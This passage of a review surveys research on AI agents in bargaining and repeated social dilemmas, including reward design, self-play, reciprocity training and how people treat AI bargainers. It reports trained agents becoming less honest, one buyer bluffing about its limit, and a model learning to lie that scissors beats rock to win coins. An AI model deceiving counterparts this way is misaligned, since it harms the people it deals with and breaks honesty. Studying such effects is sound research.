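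The directions of these price changes held for items costing up to 10,000 dollars, so they are probably not specific to cheap groceries. But all the training results come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and AI judges rated the agents' honesty. No people bargained with the agents. The lost deals were between copies of the model, so they don't show what human buyers would refuse. Because a good deal always existed, the experiment could not test whether an agent walks away when it should.

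### Learning against a fixed opponent

In about a third of the scenarios Bergemann and colleagues tested, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off. They first trained two Qwen3 models to imitate games in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had bargained with itself. They then trained the Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which did not change.

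The table shows how often the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, sold below its minimum in scenarios where no good deal was possible.

| Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| o3-mini, not used in training | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

The model learned to walk away through imitation, but reinforcement learning reversed this. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, was barely affected, and its rate stayed at or below 0.25 per cent throughout.

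Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to the reward. An agent received its share of the surplus for a profitable deal, and zero for either a losing deal or walking away. A seller with a minimum of 50 dollars who accepted 45 lost 5 dollars but received the same reward as one who refused. Only a deal could earn a positive reward, so training favoured agreement.

Becoming less selective probably helped the larger model when it was selling to GPT-4.1. The model closed 97 per cent of possible deals before imitation, 49 per cent after it, and 99 per cent after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced its share of the surplus in completed deals to about 40 per cent, but its average over all games probably rose because it no longer lost half of the possible deals.

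A reward that favours closing deals cannot fully explain the smaller model's results as a buyer. After imitation, it made deals with GPT-4.1 in about 70 per cent of games and took 41 per cent of the surplus per deal, or roughly 28 per cent averaged over all games. After reinforcement learning, its share per deal was 20 per cent, so it would have earned less even if every game had ended in a deal. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points in the total reward were for valid commands and consistent offers, so the model may have scored better on those while bargaining worse.

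This run also penalized the agent for departing from the imitation model, with a weight of 0.05 for the smaller Qwen model. The imitation model could walk away from a deal, but the agent lost that ability despite the penalty. The reward treated a losing deal as harmless, so it gave the agent no reason to walk away from one.

Liu and colleagues used a reward that does distinguish the two cases. Their agent, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, was always the buyer. With C as the seller's cost and p as the price, it received

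(B − p)/|B − C|

for a deal and 0 for no deal. The researchers call this reward verifiable because a program can calculate it from the price and the two limits, with no human or AI judge. If the seller's cost is above the buyer's budget, any deal makes the reward negative, down to −1. A bid over budget ended the game at once with a reward of −1.

The seller was an unchanging copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. In tests on products that the buyer had not seen in training, its share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24 to 84 per cent. The buyer closed 92 per cent of possible deals, up from 73, and bid over budget in 0.10 per cent of games, down from 10.35.

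The improvement was uneven. The buyer first learned to open with very low bids, and between the 12th and 20th rounds of training, sellers often walked away. It then raised its opening bids a little and closed more deals. Later it lowered them again without losing deals. The seller's refusals gave it an incentive to moderate its demands, as did the training partner that held out against the agent in Deal or No Deal.

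Liu and colleagues attribute the last stage to better persuasion, but they did not test the agent without its messages, so it may just have learned how much this seller would concede. Some of what it learned carried over to a stronger seller, GPT-5.4. Against that seller, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. But it closed 75 per cent of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91 per cent.

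One of Liu and colleagues' transcripts contains a clear bluff, although they did not measure honesty. The trained buyer, who had a budget of 56 dollars, opened at 10 and later offered 30, saying "I can go no higher". The seller accepted that offer.

If the buyer gets 84 per cent, the seller gets 16. In the ultimatum game, people in industrial societies refuse offers that low about half the time, but they know the total being divided. A seller who does not know the buyer's budget cannot tell how unequal the deal is and may accept it. The seller might instead take offence at a bid of 10 dollars for an item listed at 70. A test with human sellers would be needed to show which effect is stronger.

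Neither study is evidence about self-play, since the loss of the ability to walk away and the large gain in the buyer's share both arose with only one side learning. Both teams chose a fixed opponent to keep training stable, and Bergemann and colleagues specifically wanted to avoid two learners adapting to each other and settling into a bad equilibrium. The contrast between the two results suggests that the outcome depends heavily on whether the reward punishes a bad deal.

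### Negotiation scored as a contest

Some researchers avoid the problems of non-zero-sum self-play by turning negotiation into a zero-sum game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation to improve language models' general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent.

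In Simple Negotiation, the players trade resources whose value to each of them is private. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when each player receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss or 0 for a draw. This changes which trades are worth making. Suppose the winner is the player whose holdings gained more value. The table compares the win-or-lose reward with a reward equal to each player's own gain, listing the agent first.

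| Change in value | Reward for own gain | Reward for winning |
|---|---|---|
| No trade: 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3, 5 | 3, 5 | −1, 1 |
| 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| 5, −1 | 5, −1 | 1, −1 |

An agent rewarded for its own gain should accept a trade that gives it 3 and its partner 5, but in the contest it would lose by accepting because its partner gains more. A trade that gives both players 4 is a draw, which is worth no more than not trading, and no trade can give both players a better result than a draw. The size of a gain does not matter either, so an agent has no reason to look for trades that create a large surplus.

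Trades can still happen, because neither player can see the other's values and each may expect to gain more than the other. But an offer should make the agent wary, since a careful partner makes one only if it expects to gain more than the agent does. An agent that never trades is sure of at least a draw. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies again, but the policy it covers may be one that refuses every deal, as in the strictly competitive version of Deal or No Deal.

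*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by having a language model write new games. The model fills in the rules within fixed templates, one of them for negotiation. It cannot change the part of the template that assigns rewards, so every negotiation game it writes ends either with one winner and one loser or in a draw. After learning from a larger model's games and then from self-play, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 64.9 per cent on 13 reasoning benchmarks, up from 45.5. Most of the gain came from the larger model's games, and self-play added 2.4 points.

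Draws are rare across all the GameSmith games, which include board and betting games, so the models have not simply learned to do nothing. Neither team reports how much value the players created by trading or whether people would accept the trades. A model that trained only on Simple Negotiation won 39.1 per cent of those games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 15.6 per cent before training, but a player can win such a game by gaining only a little if the other player gains less.

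Skills from one game also carry over to others. The same negotiation specialist won 55.8 per cent of its games of Truth and Deception, which it had never practised, against models trained on the other two games. It is unknown whether a habit of refusing trades that favour the partner carries over to ordinary bargaining. Rewarding each player for its own gain would give the players a reason to agree again, but the game would no longer be zero-sum, and self-play would lose its guarantee.

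## Repeated dilemmas: self-interested training and mutual defection

In the price-bargaining experiments, each deal was separate, so neither side could later reward fair treatment or punish greed. Players who meet repeatedly can do both. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game, but agents that learn only from their own rewards usually end up defecting.

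### How repetition makes cooperation possible

The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defects. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability δ. Suppose both use a policy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. If nobody defects, each player can expect

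3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

Against grim trigger, a player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating yields at least as much if δ is at least one half, so grim trigger on both sides is then an equilibrium. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1 and the partner keeps defecting.

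Naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, tends to reach the worse equilibrium, mutual defection. Early in training, both agents act roughly at random, and neither reacts to what the other has done. Against a partner who cooperates half the time regardless of the other's moves, cooperating earns 1.5 per round on average and defecting earns 3. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and soon neither has a partner who would reward cooperation.

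It would not take many reciprocating partners to change this. Here is what a player can expect to earn in total when δ is 0.9, so that a game lasts ten rounds on average:

| Player's policy | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

In long games, grim trigger earns more than always defecting if at least one partner in 16 also plays it. When δ is 0.6, more than half must play it. Cooperation is therefore a good choice in long games even for a player who expects most partners to defect, but naive learners rarely meet a reciprocating partner who would let them learn this.

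### What people do

People often learn to cooperate under the same conditions. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. Participants played several repeated games, each with one partner and a known chance of another round. The table gives the paper's estimates of the share of people who cooperate in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma with a slightly weaker temptation to defect than the one above.

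| Games played, including this one | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Players respond strongly to the chance of another round only once they have experience; beginners hardly respond to it. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium once that chance reaches a third. But at 50 per cent, only about half of players cooperate, regardless of experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation becomes common only when it is a good choice even for someone unsure what the partner will do. For the payoffs used above and a 90 per cent chance of another round, their estimates imply that about 75 per cent of people would cooperate in the first round of their fifteenth game.

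Self-interested players who know which round is last should defect in it and, by backward induction, in every round before it. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for about a week, then stopped shifting. Around 40 per cent of the players kept trying to cooperate even when it significantly reduced their own payoffs.

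### S++ and an older learner

*Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) compared people with two algorithms that learn during the game. The first, model-based reinforcement learning, estimates how its partner responds to the previous round's moves, then works out a best response. The second, S++, starts with a set of strategies, called experts, calculated from the payoffs. Some experts offer a particular compromise and punish a partner who departs from it, others go along with a compromise without punishing, and one protects against the worst case.

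S++ chooses among its experts by comparing them with an aspiration level, the average payoff that it currently treats as achievable. It works in a cycle:

1. It sets aside any expert that could not reach the aspiration level even if all went well.
2. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for several rounds.
3. It moves the aspiration level part of the way toward the payoff it actually received, then starts again.

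If S++ tries to earn 4 by bullying its partner but keeps getting 1, its aspiration falls until an expert that offers each side 3 meets it. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of S++ learned to cooperate within 100 rounds, while two copies of the model-based learner settled on mutual defection. After 100 rounds, five of the other algorithms were still earning about as much as random play would, so they learn too slowly for use with people.

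Fifty-eight people, nearly all graduate students or postdocs, then played four repeated games of at least 50 rounds without knowing whether their partner was a person or a program. Two copies of S++ earned more together than two people did. S++ did about as well with human partners as people did, and the model-based learner did worse.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) reports that the algorithm S++ and a person reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds across four repeated games. Pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. S++ learned to cooperate much more reliably with copies of itself than with people.

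### Language models become greedy

Language models learn about cooperation from human text before any self-play training begins, so they might be expected to avoid mutual defection. To test this, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by naive self-play in three ten-round games.

One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers called the moves A and B and left out the game's name so that the models could not simply recall advice about it. In another, Split No-Comm, the players divided hats, books and balls without talking, and both could see what each item was worth to each player.

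The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each of ten coins is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise the coins are divided in proportion to the claims. Both players' hands and claims are revealed before the next round, so each can see whether the other lied.

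If both players always claim all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100, and each player averages 50 over many rounds. A player who claims everything with a losing hand gains 5 points, and the partner loses 50. Cooperation should therefore be easy to sustain. If a greedy claim ended cooperation permanently, the offender would lose an average of 22.5 points in each later round. The expected loss would exceed the gain of 5 even if there were only a 20 per cent chance of another round after each one.

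Naive self-play still led to greed in every game and model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before collapsing, while Llama and Gemma started badly and went straight to greed. In Split No-Comm, agents claimed as much as possible of every item, including items they valued less than their partner did. The fixed number of rounds does not seem to be the cause, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when the length was random.

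In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other their true hands and then each claimed all the coins. Unlike the price bargainers in the previous section, who became less honest, these agents had nothing to gain by lying, because their partner would claim everything whatever they said.

Training did produce lying when lying earned more. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that did not learn during the experiment and ran with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model was earning more than its opponent, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this and claimed fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly. Neither opponent is a leading model today, and more reasoning might well have exposed such a simple lie.

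### Rewarding the total

If self-interest causes the problem, one possible remedy is to reward each agent for the sum of both players' payoffs. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained this way averaged 49.9 when paired with each other, almost the maximum, but only 17.5 when paired with greedy agents, which averaged 50.6.

Even a player who claimed all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one would average 25 against a greedy partner. The cooperative agents must therefore have given up more than half of the coins in some rounds when the coins were worth most to them. They had trained only with partners that were also rewarded for the highest total, so they had no incentive to learn to protect themselves.

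Piche and colleagues also tried instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. This worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### Learning to reciprocate

In opponent shaping, a family of training methods, an agent accounts for how its actions affect what the other player will do or learn. In 2018, agents trained with an early method, LOLA, learned tit-for-tat. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a successor that needs less computation.

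An advantage measures how much better a player did after an action than it would normally have done. The researchers estimate it by running several games with the same random events, such as the same sequence of hands, and comparing the player's later rewards in one game with its average in the others. Naive training makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A, is positive. Advantage Alignment also uses the partner's advantage, B. The credit for the agent's action in round t is

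Aₜ + βγ × Bₜ × (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Naive training uses Aₜ alone as the credit. Bₜ is positive if the round turned out well for the partner. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has done so far, with recent rounds counting most because γ is less than 1. β scales the whole added term.

Suppose the agent has a losing hand and leaves all the coins to its partner, so that A is −0.05 and B is 0.5 on the scale used in training. The settings for Trust-and-Split were β = 2 and γ = 0.96. If the agent's advantage was 0.2 in each of the two previous rounds, the bracket comes to 0.376, and the credit is

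−0.05 + 1.92 × 0.5 × 0.376 = 0.31

The agent becomes more likely to be generous in this situation. If its advantage was −0.2 in both earlier rounds, the credit is −0.41, and the agent becomes less likely to be generous. Naive training would give a credit of −0.05 in both cases. With the extra term, the agent learns a form of reciprocity: it helps a partner when earlier rounds have gone well for it and stops when they have gone badly.

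The formula is derived by assuming that the partner tends to choose actions that have brought it high rewards. The developer needs to know both players' rewards to calculate the credit during training, but the finished agent doesn't need them.

The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for the Qwen-2.5 model that Piche and colleagues used in their main tests.

| Agent and partner | Agent | Partner |
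|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward with summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The reciprocating agents gained most of the benefit of cooperating with each other and lost little to greedy agents. They also took advantage of agents that cooperated unconditionally, including in Split No-Comm, where they averaged 134 points to an unconditional cooperator's 103.

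A naive learner trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned it more reward than acting greedily. This fits the earlier calculation, in which cooperating earns more than defecting once enough partners reciprocate.

Varying the training partners made less difference than in Overcooked, where practice with many earlier agents greatly improved teamwork. Piche and colleagues had their agents play earlier versions of themselves in about half of the training games. When they kept this but removed the extra term from the formula, every run became greedy. More partners do not help much if all of them are learning to defect. In Split No-Comm, however, agents trained with Advantage Alignment became greedy when they did not play earlier versions of themselves.

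The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs for Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which lowered the average to 41.6. If those two scored 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46. Two runs also failed in Split No-Comm, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. The failed runs eventually produced garbled language and stopped following the required format.

All three runs with another model family, Olmo 3, broke down after about 400 training steps, although the researchers had not adjusted the settings for that model. If β, the strength of the extra term, is too small, the agents become greedy. If it is too large, they can raise their credit by doing badly, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number.

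### Guilt and envy as rewards

A developer can also build a concern for fairness into the reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They used the Fehr–Schmidt model, which penalizes an agent for being behind or ahead of others, and described the two penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

The agents played video games in groups of five, where players received rewards at different times. A player who had just picked an apple was briefly ahead, even if everyone picked equally often. The agents therefore compared running totals in which older rewards counted for progressively less.

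In a game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back once a patch is bare. Players in both games could fine each other. Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both, because the benefits of cleaning and restraint come later and are shared by everyone, while picking apples rewards the picker immediately.

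Guilt raised the group's total reward in Cleanup, but envy did not. In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, even when only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined players who were picking too fast, which gave them an immediate reason to stop. Guilt also penalizes an agent early. If it lets others do the cleaning, the penalty arrives long before the apples run out.

These agents are only loosely modelled on people. The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. In the two-player formula, a responder with an envy weight of 5 would refuse any ultimatum offer below 45 per cent, but most people accept lower offers.

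### When fair agents disagree

The prisoner's dilemma has only one obvious way to cooperate, so it makes cooperation look simpler than it often is. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several ways to cooperate, each based on a reasonable idea of fairness. In one of these games, two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless they choose the same composer.

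| Joint choice | First player | Second player | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who wants the highest total payoff would choose Bach, while someone who cares most about the worse-off player would choose Stravinsky. The coin toss has the highest product of payoffs, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises. If two developers train their agents on different principles, the agents may end up with nothing, even though neither is selfish.

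The problem can arise even if nobody chooses a principle. Separate LOLA training runs settled on different outcomes in a repeated version of this game, and the resulting agents often failed when paired with each other. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, agents from separate LOLA runs cooperated.

Reciprocity can make the disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents that follow a cooperative plan and punish a partner who departs from it. The agents collected coins on a grid. They had to take some coins together, which gave the highest total reward but benefited one player more. Players could take other coins alone. Under a principle that penalises inequality, the player who gains less may take some of these coins as compensation, but a partner that aims for the highest total can mistake this for defection and punish it.

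Each score in the table is the higher of the result's scores under the two principles, and 1 is the best possible. "Either" means an agent that can follow both principles.

| One player's principle | Other player: highest total | Other player: less inequality | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

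The same pair of principles gives 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player holds which. This is probably because the principles conflict only if the player who gains less wants compensation. If the better-off player is willing to compensate and the other doesn't ask for it, there is nothing to punish.

The flexible agents first check whether their partner is following another acceptable principle, and punish the partner only if it is not. This prevents most of the failures, but a partner can exploit a flexible agent by insisting on one principle, which the flexible agent will then follow. Developers therefore have an incentive to build agents that insist. Stastny and colleagues show that some such trade-off is unavoidable, because a policy that did well against followers of every principle would no longer be an equilibrium policy.

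### Would people accept a reciprocating agent?

Piche and colleagues did not test their agents with people, and a person could easily disagree with such an agent about what counts as cooperation. In Trust-and-Split, a person might think it fair for each player to take five coins every round, whatever the hands. An agent that expects the player with the losing hand to claim nothing could treat this as greed and claim everything in return. The person would then probably think the agent had broken the agreement.

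Crandall and colleagues extended S++ into S#, which sends and interprets a fixed set of messages, such as proposals, threats and praise. Each message reflects the expert S# is currently following, so its actions usually match its messages. In the last of three studies, 66 people played three repeated games with each other or with S#, without knowing which. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#.

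Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence and clarity of intention, even though it sent more threats and hateful messages and less praise than people did. Two copies of S# cooperated more consistently than any pair that included a person. People sometimes broke promises, or defected after cooperation was well established, which almost always lowered their earnings. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, a later study, notes that S# often fails to get people to cooperate when it cannot talk to them.

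Unconditional cooperation can also fail to win people over. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas with each other or with language models, after a short conversation. The researchers instructed the models to be selfish, cooperative or fair, where fair meant balancing their own interest against the common one. People who knew they were playing with a machine cooperated with the fair models about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative models, which always kept their promises, and even less with the selfish ones.

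These models followed instructions and had no training in the game. Participants met a new partner in every round, so the fair models had no chance to reward or punish the same person later, which is what Advantage Alignment trains an agent to do.

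## How people treat AI bargainers

Wang and colleagues found that people who know they are playing with a machine may cooperate less than they would with a person. The same could be true of bargaining. Most agents that learn from human data learn from records of people dealing with each other. If people offer a machine less than they offer a person, or reject its offers more readily, those records differ from the behaviour such an agent will face.

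### Offers that nobody chose

Experimenters used computers in the ultimatum game long before computers could bargain, to test whether responders object to a low offer itself or to someone's decision to make it. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, found that responders accept small offers more often from a random device than from a person. Her result, like that of the later experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, suggests that responders care about intentions as well as amounts.

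In 2003 Alan Sanfey and four colleagues scanned responders' brains as they considered offers from people and from a computer. Responders reacted worse to low offers from people than to low offers from the computer. According to *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), Sanfey's team explained the difference by arguing that a low offer from a computer is less insulting because a computer lacks agency and intent.

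People refuse some offers for reasons other than the proposer's intentions. In *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, some responders received offers that were worse in quality, such as less desirable coins. They refused a person's offers more often than a computer's, but some refused the computer's offers too.

Later studies disagree about whether people treat artificial opponents differently from human ones. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly toward them and try to exploit them. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people mostly did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its gains.

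Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, found the reverse of the older pattern. Over 21 rounds, participants refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than those from a person. The number of rounds may have mattered, since some participants may have hoped that refusing would improve the AI's next offer.

### Who gets the machine's earnings

Participants may also have had different ideas about what happened to the machine's money. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments and found that 132 omitted this information. Only nine experiments passed the machine's earnings on to a person.

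They then varied this in an experiment with 1,198 people. Participants chose 30 times between two divisions of money, one better for themselves and one better for their partner. The table shows how often they chose the one better for their partner.

| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
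| Machine | The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |
| Machine | Not stated | 14.5% |

People who weren't told who would receive the AI's earnings behaved as if no person would. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude, partly from a follow-up survey, that people form self-serving beliefs about who gets the money. Much of the selfishness in the older experiments may therefore have come from instructions that didn't name a beneficiary. This differs from the case of an agent that bargains for a shop or a customer, where somebody does receive what it earns.

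In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a main experiment with 2,905 participants. ChatGPT made some decisions on behalf of a real participant, who kept the earnings. When the use of AI was disclosed, the other participant made one choice in case a human was deciding and another in case ChatGPT was.

| Choice | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
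|---|---|---|
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Smallest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Most common option in a coordination game | 69% | 60% |

People offered less to ChatGPT, but the minimum they would accept hardly changed. A weaker concern for fairness cannot explain the last row, since players of a coordination game only need to choose the same option. People may have doubted that ChatGPT would follow the human convention. Answering for both partners side by side may also have encouraged people to treat them differently.

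The differences disappeared when participants did not know whether a person or ChatGPT had made the decision. They treated the unknown decision-maker much as they treated a person, although they expected others to use the AI. A separate group of 647 people could identify ChatGPT's decisions only when they also saw written reasons. Records of people bargaining with each other may therefore be a good guide to how people will treat an agent they cannot identify as an AI, and a somewhat worse guide when they are told it is one.

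### Three-stage bargaining in Osaka

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 over 100 points in up to three stages. The first player makes an offer, the second can refuse and make a counter-offer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points shrink to 60 per cent of their previous value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

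Backward induction gives the selfish prediction:

1. In the last stage, the first player can keep nearly all 100 points, which is worth 60 to that player one stage earlier.
2. In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer 60 and can keep 40.
3. Those 40 points are worth 16 to the second player at the start, so the first player should open with an offer of 16.

Fu and colleagues recruited 78 people at the University of Osaka, 26 for each of three versions of the experiment, and each person played ten rounds. In the first version, people bargained with each other. In the second, they bargained with GPT-5.4, whose points had no effect on anyone's pay. In the third, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against somebody else, so conceding points to the AI could benefit another participant.

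| Measure | Facing a person | Facing AI | Facing AI, another person may benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

Almost nobody opened with an offer as low as 16, even against the AI. But people offered it about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and far fewer proposed an even split. They may have cared just as much about fairness but expected GPT-5.4 to accept less. In fact, it refused about 17 per cent of offers below 50 when nobody else could benefit. Its counter-offers averaged 58, which left it 42 points worth only 16.8 after the delay, so like many people it gave up value by refusing.

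GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games, so the acceptance rates mostly describe how people respond to that one offer. A self-interested responder should accept it, because even a later deal giving them all 100 points would be worth only 40 after the delay. In the version without a beneficiary, where the AI would not have kept its share, people refused 18 of its opening offers. Each time, they asked for terms that would earn them less money than the offer they had refused.

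Refusals nearly vanished when another person might benefit. Fu and colleagues suggest that responders did not want to hurt that person, which would fit the results on beneficiaries above. But the instructions did not explicitly mention that someone else could gain, only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. Some people may have thought they would lose money themselves if their opponent earned nothing. Each person also made several of these decisions, so the effective sample is smaller than 130 independent choices.

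If concern for whoever receives the AI's earnings explains the difference, a developer who relied on games in which the AI's points are worthless would underestimate how readily people accept offers. The developer would predict that 86 per cent of people accept an offer of 40, when 98 per cent would. The higher figure may not apply to a commercial agent either, because people may care less about a company's profits than about a fellow student's pay.

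The gap in opening offers is about 3 per cent of the total in both Osaka and the ChatGPT experiment. Henrich and colleagues found that average offers to other people differ far more than that between societies, so the choice of participants may matter more than whether they faced a machine. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 400 people in Japan with about 400 in the United States and found that the two groups treated human partners similarly in a trust game but differed in how they treated AI.

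### What people expect of an AI delegate

People may judge an AI that acts for someone by different standards than they would judge a human. Niszczota and Antoniou measured these standards in two experiments with 2,658 people in total. Participants rated how socially appropriate each possible action was, and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. This encourages people to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

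In the first experiment, either a person or a language model acting for a person divided 10 pounds in the dictator game. Participants rated the even split highest in both cases. But they rated the model's decision lower than the same decision by a person for every split that gave the recipient 7 pounds or less. The difference was largest when the recipient got 4 pounds, at about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

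In the second experiment, participants judged whether it is appropriate to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game. They thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer of 6 or more out of 10 if a language model had made it, but this was not true of low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that an overgenerous model seems unfair to the person it represents. Participants also found it about as appropriate for a language model to refuse on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse.

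These ratings measure what people think others approve of, which may differ from what the raters would do with their own money. Still, the ratings suggest that a developer cannot make an agent acceptable to everyone just by having it concede more.

Language models may concede too much by default. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everybody, and each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar.

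The researchers also wrote a Bayesian agent for the game. It keeps a list of values the other players might have, removes those that their decisions rule out, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It assumes that others accept any trade that leaves them better off, however slightly.

Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the proposer and 90 cents to the partner. These invented trades illustrate three styles of proposal:

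| Proposed trade | Proposer gains | Partner gains |
|---|---|---|
| 5 blue for 5 green | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| 5 blue for 8 green | $3.00 | $0.50 |
| 5 blue for 3 green | $0.50 | $3.00 |

People tended to propose trading equal numbers of chips, as in the first trade. Players cannot see each other's values, so an equal count is about the only kind of fairness both can check. The Bayesian agents usually asked for more chips than they gave, as in the second trade, and their partners often refused. The language models often gave more than they asked for, as in the third, and other copies of the models readily accepted.

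These differences did not show in the total gains. In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible total gain and the best language model 62 per cent. Across all versions, the Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 per cent. But each group contained only one kind of player, so the Bayesian agents' partners really did accept any gain. People who expect an even trade might refuse their proposals much more often.

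### Effects on fairness between people

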